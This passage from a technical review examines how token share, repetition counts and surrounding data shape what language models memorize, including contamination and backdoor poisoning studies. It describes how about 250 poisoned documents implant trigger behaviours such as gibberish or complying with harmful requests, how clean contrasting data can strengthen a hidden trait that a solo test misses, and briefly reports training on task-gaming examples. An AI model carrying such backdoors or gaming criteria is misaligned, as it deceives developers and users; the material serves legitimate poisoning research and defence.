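To test this prediction, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and together made up 1% of the tokens. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which gave a predicted exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152.

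With the measured exponent, a model ten times the size can learn a fact that appears about 14 ($10^{1.152}$) times less often. Suppose a fact must appear at least once every 20 million tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters to learn it. That starting frequency is made up, but the ratios between rows follow from the measured exponent.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Frequency needed | Appearances needed |
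|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 in 20 million tokens | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 1 in 20 million tokens | 10,000 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 in 284 million tokens | about 700 |

Training the same model on ten times as much text multiplies the number of appearances needed by ten. If the model is also ten times larger, the number falls slightly below the original, because the larger model's lower frequency threshold more than offsets the larger corpus. A frequency threshold can therefore look like a nearly constant count if data and model size grow in proportion. This may be relevant to the finding, covered in the next section, that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough at several model sizes.

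Gu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 model families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often facts appeared in training. Larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on less popular facts. The relationship between model size and this popularity threshold was close to a power law, but its slope differed between families. Page views are only a rough proxy for frequency, so this is weaker evidence than the biography experiments.

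### The share of a set and the frequency of a fact

How often each fact appears matters more than the whole set's share of training tokens. When the set included all 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none at shares of 10%, 20% or 30%, and the 30% share also hurt its general performance. Gu and colleagues then removed some biographies at random, so that the remaining ones appeared more often, and kept the total share low enough to avoid that harm. Accuracy was 37.5% with half of the biographies and 39.8% with 56.25% of them, but fell to almost zero with 62.5% because each biography appeared too rarely.

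Shorter wording had a similar effect. Gu and colleagues took models trained partway on general text and continued the training with real Wikipedia biographies making up 10% of the tokens. They then added compact entries that listed only a name, a birth date and an occupation, keeping the total share at 10%. Adding entries equal to 10% of the original biographies' tokens quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned, and adding 30% increased it twentyfold.

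Token share alone can't explain this result. A fact in a text of $\ell$ tokens with token share $s$ appears $s/\ell$ times per training token, so at a fixed share, the fact appears more often if the text is shorter. Appearances per training token is therefore a better unit for facts. It is proportional to token share when all the texts have the same length.

The biography runs gave similar results with 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences per batch. At a fixed share, doubling the batch size doubles how often a biography appears per update but doesn't change how often it appears per token. Batch size did affect the results in the paraphrase experiments by Lee and colleagues, but there a larger batch also lowered the studied documents' share of training tokens.

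### The same copies in a larger corpus

In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues also varied the size of the corpus while keeping the planted texts the same. These texts were passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court cases, chat logs and benchmark questions, totaling 79.9 million tokens including copies. They made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token one. An average batch contained 17 planted texts in the shorter run and 3.4 in the longer one.

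Each planted text went between two ordinary documents and always fit within one training sequence. Every model trained on the planted texts had a control model trained without them. The controls are important because training on more text improves a model in general. The 8-billion-parameter control scored 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 100 billion tokens and 54% after 500 billion, so a higher score in the longer run doesn't necessarily mean more memorization.

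As the first section mentioned, Hubble's models memorized less in the 500-billion-token run than in the 100-billion-token run at the same number of copies. This rules out repetition count as an adequate unit but doesn't show that token share is one. Token share could be tested fairly closely by comparing 256 copies in the longer run with 64 copies in the shorter run, since the first share is 80% of the second. Wei and colleagues instead compare the two runs at equal copy numbers.

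Hubble also shows how the effect of a given share depends on model size. Wei and colleagues trained models on 500 billion tokens and measured how well each model's loss separates planted texts from similar texts left out of training. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every planted text has a lower loss than every text left out.

| Copies | Passages from little-known books, 1B model | Passages from little-known books, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
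|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In each row, both models have the same repetition count and token share, yet the larger model usually scores higher. For book passages, 64 copies have the same effect on the smaller model as 16 copies on the larger one, which has about seven times as many parameters. Gu and colleagues' exponent would predict that the smaller model needs about nine times as many copies, rather than four, but they measured whether models could answer correctly, and loss changes at lower doses than answers do.

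The biographies in one experiment had to make up about 30% of the tokens, and the planted texts in the other only 0.08%. Most of the difference comes from the number of biographies and the size of the model. At a 30% share, each of Gu and colleagues' 320,000 biographies appeared about once every 107 million tokens, close to the threshold for a model with 70 million parameters. Applying their exponent to the larger Hubble model gives a threshold of about once every 26 billion tokens, or 4 copies in the 100-billion-token corpus. This is a long extrapolation between different setups, but it gives the right order of magnitude. With 16 copies in that corpus, the model could fill in personal details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt supplied the rest of the biography.

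### Timing and wording at the same share

Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, confining the planted texts to one half or one quarter of each model's training. The number of copies and their share of all tokens did not change, but when the texts were confined to one quarter, they made up about 0.32% of the tokens in that quarter instead of 0.08%.

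The final model showed no memorization of the texts when all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training. When all the copies appeared in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had trained on them throughout. In tests every 2,000 updates, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while copies were still appearing, peaked after the last one, and then declined. Share of the whole run is therefore an adequate measure of exposure for verbatim memorization only when the timing of the copies is similar.

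Copies seen late in training had a large effect in Hubble despite the falling learning rate, which had prevented such an effect in Schwarzschild and colleagues' banking task. Hubble's learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, which may explain the difference.

Changing the wording of the repeated text while keeping its share of training tokens similar had different effects on different tests. For two more models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues replaced the copies of each biography and MMLU question with different paraphrases by GPT-4.1 mini. A biography that would have had 256 identical copies instead appeared in 256 versions with the same personal details.

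In the easiest test, a model saw the original biography with one detail missing and chose that detail from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model got 100% right after training on exact copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better. The smaller model trained on paraphrases could not produce any of the details from a name. On the original MMLU questions, both models trained on paraphrases scored no better than chance.

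Like Bordt and Pawelczyk, Wei and colleagues checked whether the different kinds of planted material interfered with each other. They trained three more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with only the copyright, privacy or benchmark material planted in each model's training data. The model trained on all three kinds matched each of these models on the tests for its kind of material. The check compared averages for whole categories, so individual texts could still have affected each other.

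### Diluted test questions

Benchmark questions that end up in training data can inflate a model's score, a problem known as test-set contamination. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, showed that a larger training corpus reduces this effect. Wei and colleagues say their result extends this finding to copyrighted passages and private information.

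In a smaller corpus, one copy can be enough to raise accuracy. In the 100-billion-token Hubble runs, a single copy of a question and its answer raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Accuracy on questions that were not planted mostly did not improve, apart from small gains on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag. So how much the overall score rises depends on both how many questions leaked and how strongly the model memorized each one. If a tenth of the questions leak and accuracy on those rises by 20 points, the benchmark score rises by 2 points.

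Dilution does less to reduce the effect of a leaked question when the model grows along with the corpus. If the corpus grows tenfold, the question's share falls to a tenth, but a larger model memorizes more at a given share. If Gu and colleagues' threshold applied to test questions, a model that was also ten times larger would need slightly fewer copies of a question to memorize it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt and colleagues increased model size and training data together according to the Chinchilla rule and found that even minor contamination led to overfitting.

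### The same share with more repetition

Researchers can also keep a set of texts' share of training tokens fixed and change how many times each text repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, and the pool they came from got smaller as the number of repeats rose.

The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. In each series, the worst setting raised held-out loss by between 1.0% and 4.2% compared with training on the same number of tokens without repeats. The worst setting was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for a model with 34 million parameters, and about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for one with 344 million. Fewer repeats of a larger pool and more repeats of a smaller one generally did less harm, although in some series loss fell only slightly at high repeat counts.

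One plausible explanation is that the model can learn from a large pool that it sees only a few times, and can memorize a very small pool using little of its capacity. A medium-sized pool repeats often enough to be memorized, but memorizing it takes much more capacity. The paper finds a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated samples, so the effect does not depend on anything specific to language models.

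The paper measures the harm from repetition by estimating how much less compute a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss. At the most harmful repeat counts, it would need 19% less for the smallest model and 33% less for the largest. If the repeated tokens had simply been useless, it would have needed roughly 10% less. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on a curve fitted to only six runs, but the peak in harm is visible in the raw losses.

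The most damaging number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. Extending the fitted trend to 8 billion parameters gives about 7 repeats, but a model of that size would be more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment. The fitted exponent of 0.93 means that the most damaging pool grows slightly more slowly than compute, although the paper describes it as growing faster.

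### Different shares with the same repetition

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) report more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a limited amount of specialized text with an effectively unlimited supply of general text. In their main experiments, the specialized text was German and the general text was English.

They found that the same share could be safe with a large German corpus and harmful with a small one. If a model trains on 10 billion tokens and 9% of them are German, it makes 18 passes over a German corpus of 50 million tokens, but less than one pass over a corpus of 1 billion. When the loss on German text began to rise depended on the number of passes, whatever combination of share, corpus size and training length produced that number.

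General text could be repeated far more than the common guideline of about four passes, which comes from training on a single repeated corpus, and in some settings the best number of passes reached 15 to 20. For a German corpus of 50 million tokens, the share of training tokens that gave the best number of passes ranged from 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters to 1.9% for one with 539 million. A recommended share for German would therefore be of little use without the sizes of the corpus and the model.

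Sedova and colleagues describe the declining value of repeats with an effective amount of data. If a specialized corpus has $U$ unique tokens and the model makes $r$ passes over it, its effective size is

$$U\left[1 + r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

The constant $r_1$ sets how quickly repeats lose value. If it is 10, four passes over the corpus count as about 3.6 passes' worth of fresh text, and 20 passes count as about 9.5. The total can't exceed 11, however many passes the model makes. The general text has no such limit, because the model keeps getting new examples of it.

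Repeating a small dataset may also work less well than training on broader data. Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality and used only the top 1% as their specialized corpus, which meant repeating it many times. They compared this with the documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the broader set.

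The best number of passes also depends on the kind of text. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models did best with about five passes over mathematical text but fewer over Wikipedia, code and medical text. The best number hardly changed with the amount of unique text, so mathematical text made up from 12.5% to 50% of the training tokens at five passes.

Li and colleagues found that the best number of passes over a text was higher when the text was easier to predict. The best number of passes had a correlation of −0.944 with the lowest loss a model reached, 0.400 with model size, and 0.018 with the amount of unique text. The −0.944 correlation comes from only four kinds of text, which differ in many ways besides their loss. Li and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that repetition teaches the model both useful patterns and noise. They argue that noisier text has a higher minimum loss,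 and that the harm from fitting its noise outweighs the benefit of further learning after fewer passes.

### Corrupted text

The share of training text that is corrupted is a natural measure of the overall damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with different amounts of corrupted text. The corrupted examples were conversations in which the user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times. The assistant answered with random text in one set of runs and with French translations of English documents in another.

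They tested the models on ordinary text and measured perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$ nats per token. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately a power of the corrupted share $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity with corrupted text}}{\text{perplexity without it}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ determines how much a small share of corrupted text matters. If 10% corrupted text raises perplexity by 10%, then 1% corrupted text raises it by 1% when $a$ is 1, but by only 0.1% when $a$ is 2.

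A simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A model fully trained on clean text is at a minimum of the loss. A small share of corrupted text shifts its parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were generally not whole numbers, and they changed during training. They started near 1, then fell in smaller models and rose in larger ones. The constant $C$ also depended on model size and training time. So the corrupted share predicts the damage well for a particular model at a particular point in training, but the rate at which damage grows with share is not the same across models and training times.

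Halder and colleagues offer an explanation based on rare features of the data. They analyze a simplified regression model in which each example provides information about one feature. If every feature has many examples, the clean examples dilute the corrupted ones, and the effect on each feature depends on the corrupted share. If a feature has only a few clean examples, a single corrupted one can cause a large error, and a higher share mainly increases the number of affected features. The two cases have different exponents, which are 1 and 0.5 for one distribution of the data. It is uncertain how well this carries over to language models, because the argument requires further assumptions about their training.

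All the compared runs used the same number of tokens, so runs with more corrupted text also had less clean text. Having less clean text may account for part of the increase in perplexity, though probably only a small part when the corrupted share is low.

### Overall performance and individual texts

Token share has a more direct connection to overall performance than to individual facts or passages. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text comes from a corrupted source, the loss that training minimizes is

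$$(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The share is the weight of the corrupted text, and perplexity on clean text measures how well the model still does on the rest. This argument is limited because the formula treats each source as an unlimited supply of fresh text. In the experiments with a constant 10% share, the repeated pool was finite, and the loss varied with the pool's size. Even for overall performance, then, share needs to come with a repetition count.

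A model can memorize a text that makes up a tiny share of its training tokens. Hubble's book passages are 1,000 characters long, or about 250 tokens. Even 256 copies of one passage fill only 0.000013% of the 500-billion-token corpus, yet the loss on such passages separated them almost perfectly from passages left out of training. All the planted texts together had no clear effect on general ability. In the 100-billion-token runs, for example, the 1-billion-parameter models with and without planted texts both scored 36% on a difficult set of science questions. A developer who tracked only average performance would not have noticed the memorization.

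## Absolute number of examples and the effect of surrounding data

Researchers can test whether an effect depends on document count or token share by planting a fixed number of documents in corpora of different sizes. A larger corpus weakened the effect of planted passages, biographies and test questions, but made almost no difference to a planted trigger-conditioned behavior. In some recent experiments, adding other data made a planted behavior much stronger.

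### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in training data that teach a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger appears in its prompt. Security researchers call such a behavior a backdoor and the planted examples poisoned data. Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, so the number of poisoned documents would grow with the corpus.

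The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and corpus. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in total. To measure the effect, they had each model continue 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded.

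With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every size, but the attack never succeeded with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
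| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In every row, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, so the number needed varied by a factor of less than 2.5. Token share does not predict the number needed here, because a fixed share would have required 43 times as many documents in the largest corpus as in the smallest.

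The evidence is weaker for a model of fixed size, because the corpora used for each of the two smaller models differ only fourfold in size. The final results alone are consistent with the number of poisoned documents needed growing by up to 58% with each doubling of the corpus. Results from during training narrow this range, because the gibberish appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in all the runs, most consistently in those with 500.

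In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a much wider range of shares at one model size. They took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it for 300 more steps, using poisoned examples to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. These examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, whatever their share. The amount of clean data before the poisoning also made no difference. At the same learning rate, models that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches all learned the behavior from about four fully poisoned batches.

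The result also held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They summarized the success rate with $n$ training examples, of which $\beta$ were poisoned, as

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

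To keep the success rate constant, $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$ has to stay constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises $\ln n$ by a factor of 5/3, and about 3.4 additional poisoned examples offset that increase. Keeping the poisoned share of the data constant would require 100 times as many poisoned examples. The formula only describes the data. It came from an automated search through simple expressions, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

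The learning rate affected the required number of examples far more than the amount of clean data did. In an experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language switch, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The required number is therefore specific to a training setup, even where it barely depends on the size of the dataset.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviors in this setup. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested more complex behaviors and found little effect at very low poisoning rates. In a single run where 2,500 poisoned documents made up 0.0005% of the corpus, the behavior appeared on about 1.4% of prompts.

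### Examples per batch and later clean training

In the Pythia experiments, the model needed more poisoned examples when they filled a larger share of each poisoned batch. The shares were 10%, 25% or 50%, and poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The interval between poisoned batches hardly affected the number of examples needed.

Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a behavior. Each batch produces only one update, however many poisoned examples it contains. If a behavior took ten such updates, ten poisoned examples would be enough with one per batch, but with 512 per batch the model would go through 5,120. The number of updates is also an imperfect unit, because the model needed slightly fewer of them when batches contained a higher share of poisoned examples.

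In the main experiment, the 250 documents were spread so thinly that most probably fell into different batches. The number of documents was then almost the same as the number of poisoned updates, so comparing the 72 models can't show which of the two matters.

Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia models until the trigger worked nearly 100% of the time in each, then trained them on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds depending on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Because they tested only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kind makes the behavior last longest.

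Order also mattered in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came at the end, the model needed more of them after 10,000 ordinary examples than after 1,000. The researchers had no good explanation for this. The finding that the number needed stays nearly constant therefore applies to poisoned examples scattered at random, and the amount of clean data can matter in other arrangements.

### Why dilution weakens some effects and not others

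This table compares the backdoor experiments with two studies in which dilution weakened the effect: the Hubble runs by Wei and colleagues, and the experiments on leaked test questions in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. It includes only comparisons between models of the same size.

| Planted material | Parameters | Dilution | Change in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for gibberish | 600 million and 2 billion | 4 times | Little or none |
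| Trigger for switching language | 6.9 billion | 50 times | Little or none |
| Trigger for complying with harmful requests | 8 billion | 100 times | Little or none |
| Test questions, 12 copies each | 124 million | 7.5 times | From 18 points of extra accuracy to no clear effect |
| Passages, biographies and test questions | 8 billion | 5 times | Weaker on nearly all tests |

One possible explanation is that Souly and colleagues used larger models for their larger corpora, which could cancel out the dilution. The experiments on leaked test questions support this. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies of each question raised accuracy on those questions by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in a model with 1.6 billion. When the model and corpus grew together, at about 20 tokens per parameter, the number of copies had the following effects.

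| Parameters | Share of each question, relative to the first row | Extra accuracy, 4 copies | Extra accuracy, 12 copies | Extra accuracy, 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1 | 5.9 points | 14.7 points | 54.2 points |
| 350 million | 1/3 | 11.0 points | 25.2 points | 50.8 points |
| 774 million | 1/6 | 15.6 points | 32.1 points | 46.9 points |
| 1.6 billion | 1/13 | 15.6 points | 30.3 points | 43.3 points |

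Four copies had more than twice the effect in the largest model as in the smallest, although each question's share of the corpus had fallen to a thirteenth. The effect of 144 copies declined with model size because accuracy on those questions was already near its ceiling, at least 95% in all four models, while accuracy on other questions rose. So even for specific texts, a fixed number of copies does not lose its effect when model and corpus grow in proportion.

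This removes much of the apparent conflict. The exponent Gu and colleagues measured for biographies implies something similar for the main series of backdoor runs: the number of documents needed would fall by a factor of about 1.6 between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, a drop small enough to fit between 100 and 250 documents. But model size can't explain the first three rows of the earlier table, where it did not change.

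The way researchers score the outcome could also hide dilution. Once a trigger works nearly every time, a somewhat weaker association may not show in the results. Accuracy over thousands of test questions is more sensitive, because some questions are always close to the point where the answer changes. The backdoor results therefore probably look more uniform than they are. However, the backdoor runs agreed partway through training too, when the effect was still growing and had room to differ. Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't account for all sudden changes, since Gu and colleagues saw the critical share in validation loss as well as in accuracy.

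Whether an effect depends mainly on the number of examples or on their share of the training data seems to have more to do with what researchers measure than with whether the score is graded. Some of the corrupted text that Halder and colleagues used also paired an unusual cue with random text, but at the larger shares they tested, the damage to predictions on ordinary text followed the share. The same kind of document can therefore have one effect that depends mainly on how many there are and another that depends mainly on their share.

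A third explanation is that a backdoor is a single simple rule. All 250 documents teach the same association between a trigger and gibberish, whereas 250 different test questions each teach something different, which the model sees only once. A few hundred examples can also be enough to learn a simple rule in a very different setting. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), a small model called BabyBERTa did better than chance on a simple rule after four repetitions of 400 examples, or ten repetitions of 200.

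Simplicity isn't sufficient, though. Calculating a slope is also a simple rule, but in experiments by Gu and colleagues, models learned it only when its share of the training data passed a critical level. BabyBERTa's accuracy fell gradually as the share of training data contradicting its rule rose. The backdoor experiments had almost no contradicting data. The trigger appeared almost only in the poisoned documents, so the clean text contained almost nothing that would make the model unlearn what follows it.

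A cue can protect a behavior from dilution. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, which made 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions and answers cut this to between 3% and 6%, about the same as the original model. When they then added a cue to the 1,500 examples but not to the ordinary data, 49% to 54% of the answers were harmful with the cue in the prompt, and at most about 5% without it.

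Both sets had 1,500 poisoned examples among 31,500, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples explains the difference. There were only two runs of each kind, and the cue was itself a request for malicious behavior, which may have contributed to the effect. But a meaningless tag had a similar effect with 6,000 poisoned examples.

The evidence best supports a combination of a simple rule and a cue that the other data do not interfere with. Larger models help keep the required number of examples constant as corpora grow, and saturated scores may hide some remaining dilution. Nobody has yet run the most direct test, which would be to plant specific texts and a backdoor in the same corpus and vary its size while keeping the model fixed.

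### When clean data makes a behavior stronger

Clean data had little effect in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, but in the main experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the behavior they were testing for barely appeared without it. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no words. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, such as "Tell me a short story."

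Such lists can pass on a trait through subtle statistical patterns, an effect called subliminal learning. When trained on the 5,000 lists alone, the model never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction to use German. After training on the combined data, the model answered in German on 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and on none that mentioned other names.

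The extra training steps don't explain this. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%.

The effect peaked at an intermediate share of poisoned lists. With 30,000 lists in total, the model answered Michael in German 0% of the time when none of the lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% when all of them were. A second series of runs showed the same rise and fall, but the rate was 36.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked when 35% were.

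The model also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, the results at the end of training were as follows.

| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

Repeating the lists made little difference. In the runs above, the model saw each list ten times. When it instead saw ten times as many different lists (50,000 poisoned and a million clean) once each, with the same number of training steps and the same share of poisoned lists, it answered Michael in German 84% of the time. The rates were 72% and 77% in two sets of runs with repeated lists. Total exposures therefore predicted this outcome reasonably well.

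The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples answered Michael with outdated bird names, which can lead a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B did so in 8% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples that answered other users with current bird names raised this to 72%. These rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. The researchers checked 220 answers from another model in the same experiment, all of which the judge had marked as 19th-century, and agreed with the judge on about 56% of them.

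The effect also appeared with examples of an AI gaming a task's criteria after being told to. After training on those examples alone, the model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the prompt repeated the instruction. The rate was 15.7% when the examples made up 20% of a set of the same size and the rest were normal answers under a normal instruction. Both runs had the same number of training steps, but each rate is the highest that run reached during training.

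### A regression with two explanations

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a simple regression. Every poisoned example has two features, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. The model could associate German with either feature and fit the poisoned examples equally well. Only the association with Michael shows up in the test, because the questions mention the name without asking for a list.

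Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{name}}$ be the parts of the trait that the model associates with each feature, with the full trait equal to 1. The regression also penalizes changes from the original model by $a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{name}}^2$. Because the task affects the whole format of the prompt and answer, while the name is a single word, a small change in the weights is enough to associate the trait with the task. This makes $a$ much smaller than $c$. Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration.

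Suppose there are very many poisoned examples and no clean ones. The two parts then have to add up to almost exactly 1, and the split with the lowest penalty gives the name

$$\frac{a}{a+c} = \frac{50}{1{,}550} \approx 3\%$$

Each clean list shows the task without the trait, so associating the trait with the task causes an error of $b_{\text{task}}^2$ on each one. With 1,500 clean lists, the total penalty for that association rises from 50 to 1,550 times $b_{\text{task}}^2$, and the name's part becomes 1,550/3,050, or 51%. With 100,000 clean lists, the name's part becomes 98.5%.

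For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the regression minimizes

$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{name}})^2 + (a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{name}}^2$$

where $q$ measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$b_{\text{name}} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

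For $q=1$, the term $c/n_p$ is large when there are too few poisoned examples, and the last term is large when there is too little contrast.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Part of the trait associated with the name |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6% |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 83% |
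| 27,000 | 3,000 | 65% |

The explanation assumes only that German answers become more common as the association with the name gets stronger, so these percentages do not predict how often the model answers in German. The explanation reproduces the rise with clean data, the minimum number of poisoned examples and the peak at an intermediate share.

For a large training set of fixed size, the formula puts the peak at a poisoned share of $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is 50% when $q$ is 1. The measured peaks at 30% and 35% imply a $q$ of about 0.2 to 0.3. That seems low for clean lists that answer nearly the same prompts, so the regression gets the shape of the curve right but probably doesn't fully explain it.

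Measurements inside the models fit the explanation better. Clarke and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to speak German shifted the models' internal activations by 736 on their scale. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the activations shifted in the same direction by 100 for prompts with Michael and by 51 for prompts with other names. After training on the mixture, the shift was 600 for prompts with Michael and hardly any for prompts with other names. The first model had thus picked up a tendency toward German on all prompts, but it was too weak to change the model's answers.

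The regression predicts that poisoned examples alone never have much effect, but a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and did so every time after 200,000. The regression also does not account for batch size. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, training in batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples never produced the behavior, while batches of 128 or 256 sometimes did.

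This batch result also counts against the idea that the number of poisoned updates generally determines the effect. Over ten passes, about 4,800 updates would include at least one poisoned list with batches of 16, compared with about 2,800 with batches of 256, yet the model trained with the smaller batches gave no German answers. The behavior appeared when batches were large enough to contain about one poisoned list on average. Perhaps the model learns the contrast more easily when both kinds of list contribute to the same update, but the experiments do not establish this.

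### The same count and share with different results

In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the training data was enough to predict the model's behavior. Training on the same 5,000 poisoned lists led to German answers 0% or 72% of the time, depending on the clean data. When poisoned lists made up 2.5% of the examples, Gemma never answered in German after training on 750 among 30,000, but did so 92% of the time in a run with 2,500 among 100,000.

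The effect of poisoned examples can depend on the surrounding data even when their number and share of all examples stay the same. With 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 34% of the time. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with 20,000 general instructions and answers, the rate was 0%. Unlike the general examples, the clean lists showed the same task without the name and the trait.

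The near-constant number of poisoned examples in the experiments by Souly and colleagues may depend on the same kind of contrast. Their pretraining corpora consisted almost entirely of ordinary text without the trigger, so even the smallest contained many examples of normal continuation. In fine-tuning, they matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold added only harmless instructions, so the ratio of poisoned to directly contrasting examples stayed at one to one. These experiments show that extra data barely matters once the contrast is present, but they don't establish how many poisoned examples a model would need without it.

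Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining, where some contrast is almost always present. In fine-tuning, a developer could train on a suspicious set of examples alone, find no effect, and still produce a backdoor by adding the set to a larger collection of similar data.

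## Gradient influence

Gradient influence depends on the trained model as well as the data, so it could in principle explain why some of Clarke and colleagues' models answered in German and others didn't. Counting poisoned lists could not explain this difference.

Each influence score applies to one training example and one query, which is the output the researcher wants to explain. The query might be a sentence the model wrote or the correct answer to a question.

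### From retraining to gradients

The most direct measure is the leave-one-out effect. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters after training on all $n$ examples, and $\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after training on all of them except $z$. The effect of $z$ on the query $q$ is

$$\Delta(z,q) = L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta)$$

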